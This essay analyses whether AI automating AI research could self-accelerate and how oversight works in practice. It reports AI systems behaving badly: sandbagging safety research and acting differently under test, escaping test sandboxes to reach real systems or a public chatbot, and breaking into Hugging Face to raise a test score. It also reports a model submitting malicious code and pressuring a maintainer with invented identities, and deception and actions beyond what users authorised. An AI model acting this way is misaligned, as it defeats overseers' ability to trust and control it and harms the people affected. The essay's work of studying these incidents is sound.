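An AI agent's unreliability slows research less when people can spot its failures quickly. Suppose an agent has a 46 percent chance of completing a three-hour task, and a researcher who finds a failure does the task from scratch. If checking takes half an hour, the researcher spends about 2.1 hours on the task on average, almost a third less than without the agent. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to about 3.1 hours, slightly more than without the agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes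 that work which looks finished can need substantial correction.

### When the loop would sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, that pace could stop increasing. Economists who model AI speeding up its own research ask whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) distinguishes two ways AI progress helps research. It raises capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks. Tadepalli argues that neither can replace the other, just as no number of first-year students could do the work of an exceptional researcher.

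If AI can do half of research tasks and people must do the rest, even unlimited compute would raise total research output only 5.9-fold, using Tadepalli's estimate of how easily one kind of task can substitute for another. If AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370-fold. But automating more tasks doesn't help much without more efficient AI, because the same chips have to be split among more tasks.

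The model gives each kind of progress a return, the number of times it doubles when total past research effort doubles:

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{\lambda\,\eta}{\beta} \qquad r_{\text{capability}} = \frac{\lambda\,\mu}{(1-\sigma)\,\beta}$$

Here *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* is lower if parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. When AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by *η* percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by *μ* percent. *σ* is how easily tasks can substitute for one another. Capability doubles when the ceiling on output doubles. The loop sustains itself only if both returns are above one.

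| Return | Central estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Tadepalli drew each input at random from its plausible range, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations. The result is close to even because the central estimate for efficiency, 1.07, is barely above one. Doubling all the research ever done would raise the growth rate by only 5 percent at that value, and would lower it by 13 percent if efficiency were 0.8.

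Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of this rate differ about tenfold. Anthropic showed METR its historical data on the efficiency of its methods, so at least one company could help narrow the range.

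Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that assumes AI has already taken over all AI research, so no human tasks slow it down. The outcome then depends on the return on efficiency alone, which Eth and Davidson thought could well be above one. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a 60 percent chance that the loop would produce more than three years of progress in less than one. They gave about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth, which would be close to AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump.

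Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he means by strength what Tadepalli means by a return, the return today is 0.1 to 0.2, well below Tadepalli's interval. But Naam is describing the loop as it currently works, and the return could change as agents take over more of the research. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

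All of these estimates leave out factors that could matter a great deal. Tadepalli's model, for example, covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for training new models or testing ideas, which Tadepalli thinks explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. The 49 percent figure therefore doesn't account for every bottleneck.

### Thresholds, warnings and bottlenecks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, expect smooth progress to have sudden results. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each produces 0.99 new ones on average, none are left after a thousand generations, but if each produces 1.01, there are about 21 million. Tadepalli's model has the same kind of threshold at a return of one.

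Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains except for being three or four times larger, and that human brains grew gradually as humans evolved. They think AI could cross a comparable threshold when some missing ability, such as long-term memory, becomes good enough. Nobody knows where such thresholds are, so Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act before one is visible. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, because they think AI that surpasses people slowly would be just as deadly.

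Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that very powerful AI will arrive before incredibly powerful AI and will already have transformed the world by then. In reply to the chimpanzee argument, he said that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change in what it favoured could make a huge difference. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every model as useful as they can. He made his view testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent normally.

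Christiano and Yudkowsky found a smaller disagreement they could test sooner. In 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. AI models reached that standard in 2025. This is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, because his estimate was about twice Christiano's. People who expect gradual progress can also underestimate how fast it will be.

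Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating research tasks will necessarily speed up progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor point out that scientists publish far more papers than they used to without making discoveries correspondingly faster. If the bottleneck is choosing good questions or waiting for results, faster coding mostly adds to the work held up at that step. When half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to finish, making all the other work instantaneous would only double its pace.

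Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to become collaborators and then independent researchers, but they disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The numbers don't represent the whole field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers found some of them through personal contacts or their publications on this subject.

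Seventeen of the 25 expected the companies to keep more of their best research models to themselves. The reason they gave most often was competition, followed by the shortage of compute. A startup founder disagreed because the companies must show investors growing revenue. The pressures to withhold and to release models were both visible in 2026, when Anthropic released new models but also had three unreleased ones that had finished training between July and October. If the gap between internal and public models widens, progress could look gradual from outside while it accelerates inside a company.

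The positions differ most clearly on what should happen as agents take over more of the research.

| Position | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares on thresholds | a small improvement lets one company's models pull far ahead | abilities keep growing in step with inputs even after AI does all the research |
| Christiano | world output doubles in four years before the fastest AI progress | a runaway loop starts while the economy is growing normally |
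| Narayanan | agents do most research tasks but models improve no faster | progress speeds up with each new set of automated tasks |
| Forethought on the loop | efficiency more than doubles for each doubling of research effort | the pace falls unless companies keep adding chips |

So far the evidence fits Christiano's expectation that AI will be a powerful assistant before it can do research alone. But if a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI began in 2027, he would be wrong about the economy, even if each model had been only slightly better than the last. Anthropic's record counts against Narayanan's view if METR is right about the cause. OpenAI has accelerated much less, which suggests that heavy use of agents doesn't double the pace everywhere.

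## Reliance on AI and oversight of it in practice

Anthropic now releases a new leading model about every eight weeks. Downer argues that jetliners became safe because manufacturers changed them slowly and learned from their long service. AI companies have much less time to learn between versions, but far more users to learn from.

| Anthropic's leading public models | Released in 2026 | Days since the last |
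|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 48 |

OpenAI kept a similar pace, releasing GPT-5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.2 between March and November. Calls for restraint haven't changed release schedules much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei published an essay asking the industry to pace itself.

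### What carries over between models

Some evidence about one model does apply to the next. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, as Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so most of what testers learn about one is true of the other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from experience with earlier Claude models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in later ones. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend.) One weakness the report lists in this argument is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

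Tendencies changed from one model to the next in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack other people's software in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Astra also secretly did worse work on safety research, which Sol had not done.

An aircraft engineer can list the parts that differ from the previous version, but nobody can usefully do this for a model's billions of weights. Developers therefore have to test each new model's behaviour again. Anthropic warns that "safer than its predecessor" only means a better score on tests that somebody built, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and Anthropic thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect, according to Kumari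 in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Learning from many users

AI companies could, in principle, gather in weeks the kind of evidence that takes aircraft makers decades. The world's jetliners would need about 87 years to fly the three billion hours needed to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. A model that handled 100 million conversations a day would reach three billion in a month, and its developer could then correct every copy at once.

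This advantage depends on people recognising failures when they happen. If they recognise only a share *p* of them, the number of conversations without a known failure has to be larger:

$$N = \frac{\ln 20}{p \times 10^{-9}}$$

If people recognise one failure in a thousand, the month becomes 82 years, and the advantage over jetliners is gone.

A missing safeguard can be harder to notice than a plane crash because it may produce no complaints. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that the gap weakened the assessment for known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who wanted help with such weapons had no reason to report the failure.

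Having many users also helps less when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the first failure may already do the damage. Attackers search for rare failures on purpose, so the failure rate in ordinary use doesn't predict what they will find. Some of the riskiest uses also have few users. For example, AI companies give their own agents access to internal systems, often using models they haven't released to the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

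### Finding and investigating failures

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real computer systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic found this incident in August, it had released Opus 4.6 and three more leading models.

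Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. No aviation investigator could review experience on that scale, but Anthropic ran the search only after it knew what to look for.

Investigators can also replay an AI failure. In a July test by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. Anthropic later restarted the model many times from one point in the transcript, and it began the attack in 83 percent of the runs. Three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project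 in test*. Replays like these make causes much easier to study than they are after a crash. Because the rates differed so much between models, a lesson from one may not apply to another.

Finding a fault in one model doesn't guarantee that the next will be free of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in the documentation for earlier models.

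Fast detection helps only if somebody acts on it. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

### Reporting incidents

Aviation investigators publish their findings, so companies can learn from each other's crashes. Reporting of AI incidents is newer and patchier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But the law's definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and serious loss of control, and the reports aren't public. It probably wouldn't cover a break-in during a test if nobody was hurt, although other developers could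 learn from a near miss like that.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks incidents through news coverage. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, cautions that this method can give early warning but does not fully measure harm, because journalists cover some subjects more than others. Much of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies' own announcements.

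### How quickly people come to rely on AI

Frequent releases matter less if people are slow to depend on them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are slow to do so where mistakes have serious consequences. After companies turn a model into a product and individuals start using it, organisations still have to change their routines, and in fields like medicine they also have to satisfy regulators and avoid lawsuits. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They expect the use of AI in such fields to lag decades behind what it can do, which would leave plenty of time to find its faults.

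Xavier's review of research on government supports part of this. To adopt AI successfully, public agencies must also change their procedures and decide who is accountable for its mistakes, even with a better model.

Use has spread much faster inside AI companies. At OpenAI, legal and human resources staff have taken up agents at nearly the same rate as technical staff, according to the newsletter One Useful Thing. A quarter of the company's workers have at least four agents running at once at some point each week. But OpenAI sells these agents, so it isn't a typical workplace, and adoption in its legal department doesn't show how much courts or hospitals rely on AI.

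AI research itself is a better counterexample. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's observation that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks, which Amodei called ordinary business. No outside regulator had to approve this work, even though a mistake in it could affect every later model.

So Narayanan and Kapoor appear to be right about organisations that need somebody else's permission, but not about criminals or organisations that can decide for themselves. *AI is not normal technology* also objects that gradual early effects don't prove AI is like earlier technologies.

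Slow institutions may also prepare for AI models that are already out of date. One Useful Thing points out that organisations that wrote their AI plans before the winter of 2025 were planning for systems that could do a couple of hours of work. A few months later, a single prompt could produce sixteen hours of work or more.

### Outside reviews

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its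 methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

A current model's limited ability is little reason to trust the next model, which will be more capable. Similarly, the good record of older radiation machines was a poor guide to the safety of the Therac-25.

The review was also relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

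Reviews can also come too late to affect the models they cover. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November. Between those dates, Anthropic released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.2 came out four days after the review.

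Giving outside evaluators closer access might shorten the delay. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Judging each model separately can also hide gradual drift, as it did with artificial hips. In one of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, expert teams had 16 hours to work on a task with a model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results of teams using Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 working days without the model. For Mythos 5.2, released seven weeks later, the estimate was 15 days. Anthropic decided that the newer model hadn't crossed the next threshold, and no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this method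 would catch a decisive change before it happened.

Anthropic can also rewrite the policy that sets these thresholds. Karnofsky (2024) defends this flexibility in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argues that mature research on AI risk could take decades, so companies should publish rough safety rules early and improve them as they find problems. Oversight would then develop gradually too, but a company under commercial pressure can also use revisions to loosen its rules. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped an earlier commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility.

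### Attempts to slow a step

According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first major language model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public altogether. It was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, which could use it to repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't make one generally available until June, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

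The restriction gave people back only part of the time they had lost. In April, Mythos was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, which would have reached that level in September. The public got Fable 5, which was about as capable, in June, still three months ahead of the trend.

The United States government evidently has the power to stop a released model within weeks. In June it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access. The government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. It had acted over national security concerns, however, and not because of an accident.

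OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. It also gave up less readily on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had found it hard to make a model more persistent without also making it overstep. This is good evidence that tests can lead a company to withhold a model before it harms anybody. However, OpenAI gave up little by withholding this one, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but thinks a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

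OpenAI also interrupted training after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It did so again after the escape to the chatbot in September.

On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called this substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median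 of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. Tech Trenches says that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The wait will hardly slow the company, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them 10 percent faster, they would lose a little over one day of progress. The wait also gives the company time to notice problems, though a fault like the one from January could easily go unnoticed for longer. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's releases this year.

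All the voluntary delays were short, and competition is an obvious reason. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), companies now compete to look careful while trying not to slow down so much that they lose customers.

### Capacity to absorb the results

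Extra time helps only if people can use it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its models have found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 percent had a recorded fix.

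If the fixes all date from the seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers completed about 31 a month. At that rate, fixing the remaining flaws would take 13 years, and a six-week delay would allow time for fewer than 50 more fixes. The real situation is probably better, since repairs can be missing from a ledger, some flaws are minor and maintainers may speed up. But a person still has to confirm each flaw and change the program without breaking something else, and users then have to install the new version. Until they do, a list of flaws is also useful to attackers.

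Theoretical computer scientists have a similar problem with research papers. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions. By November, its public list for 2027 had 1,665. At three reviews per paper, that would mean about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Every submission therefore now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so a careless one can damage a reputation. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The committee calls the rules experimental.

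A computer can check some of these proofs, but it can't make reviewers understand why a result matters. The video requirement makes authors help with this, but it also adds 1,665 videos for reviewers to watch.
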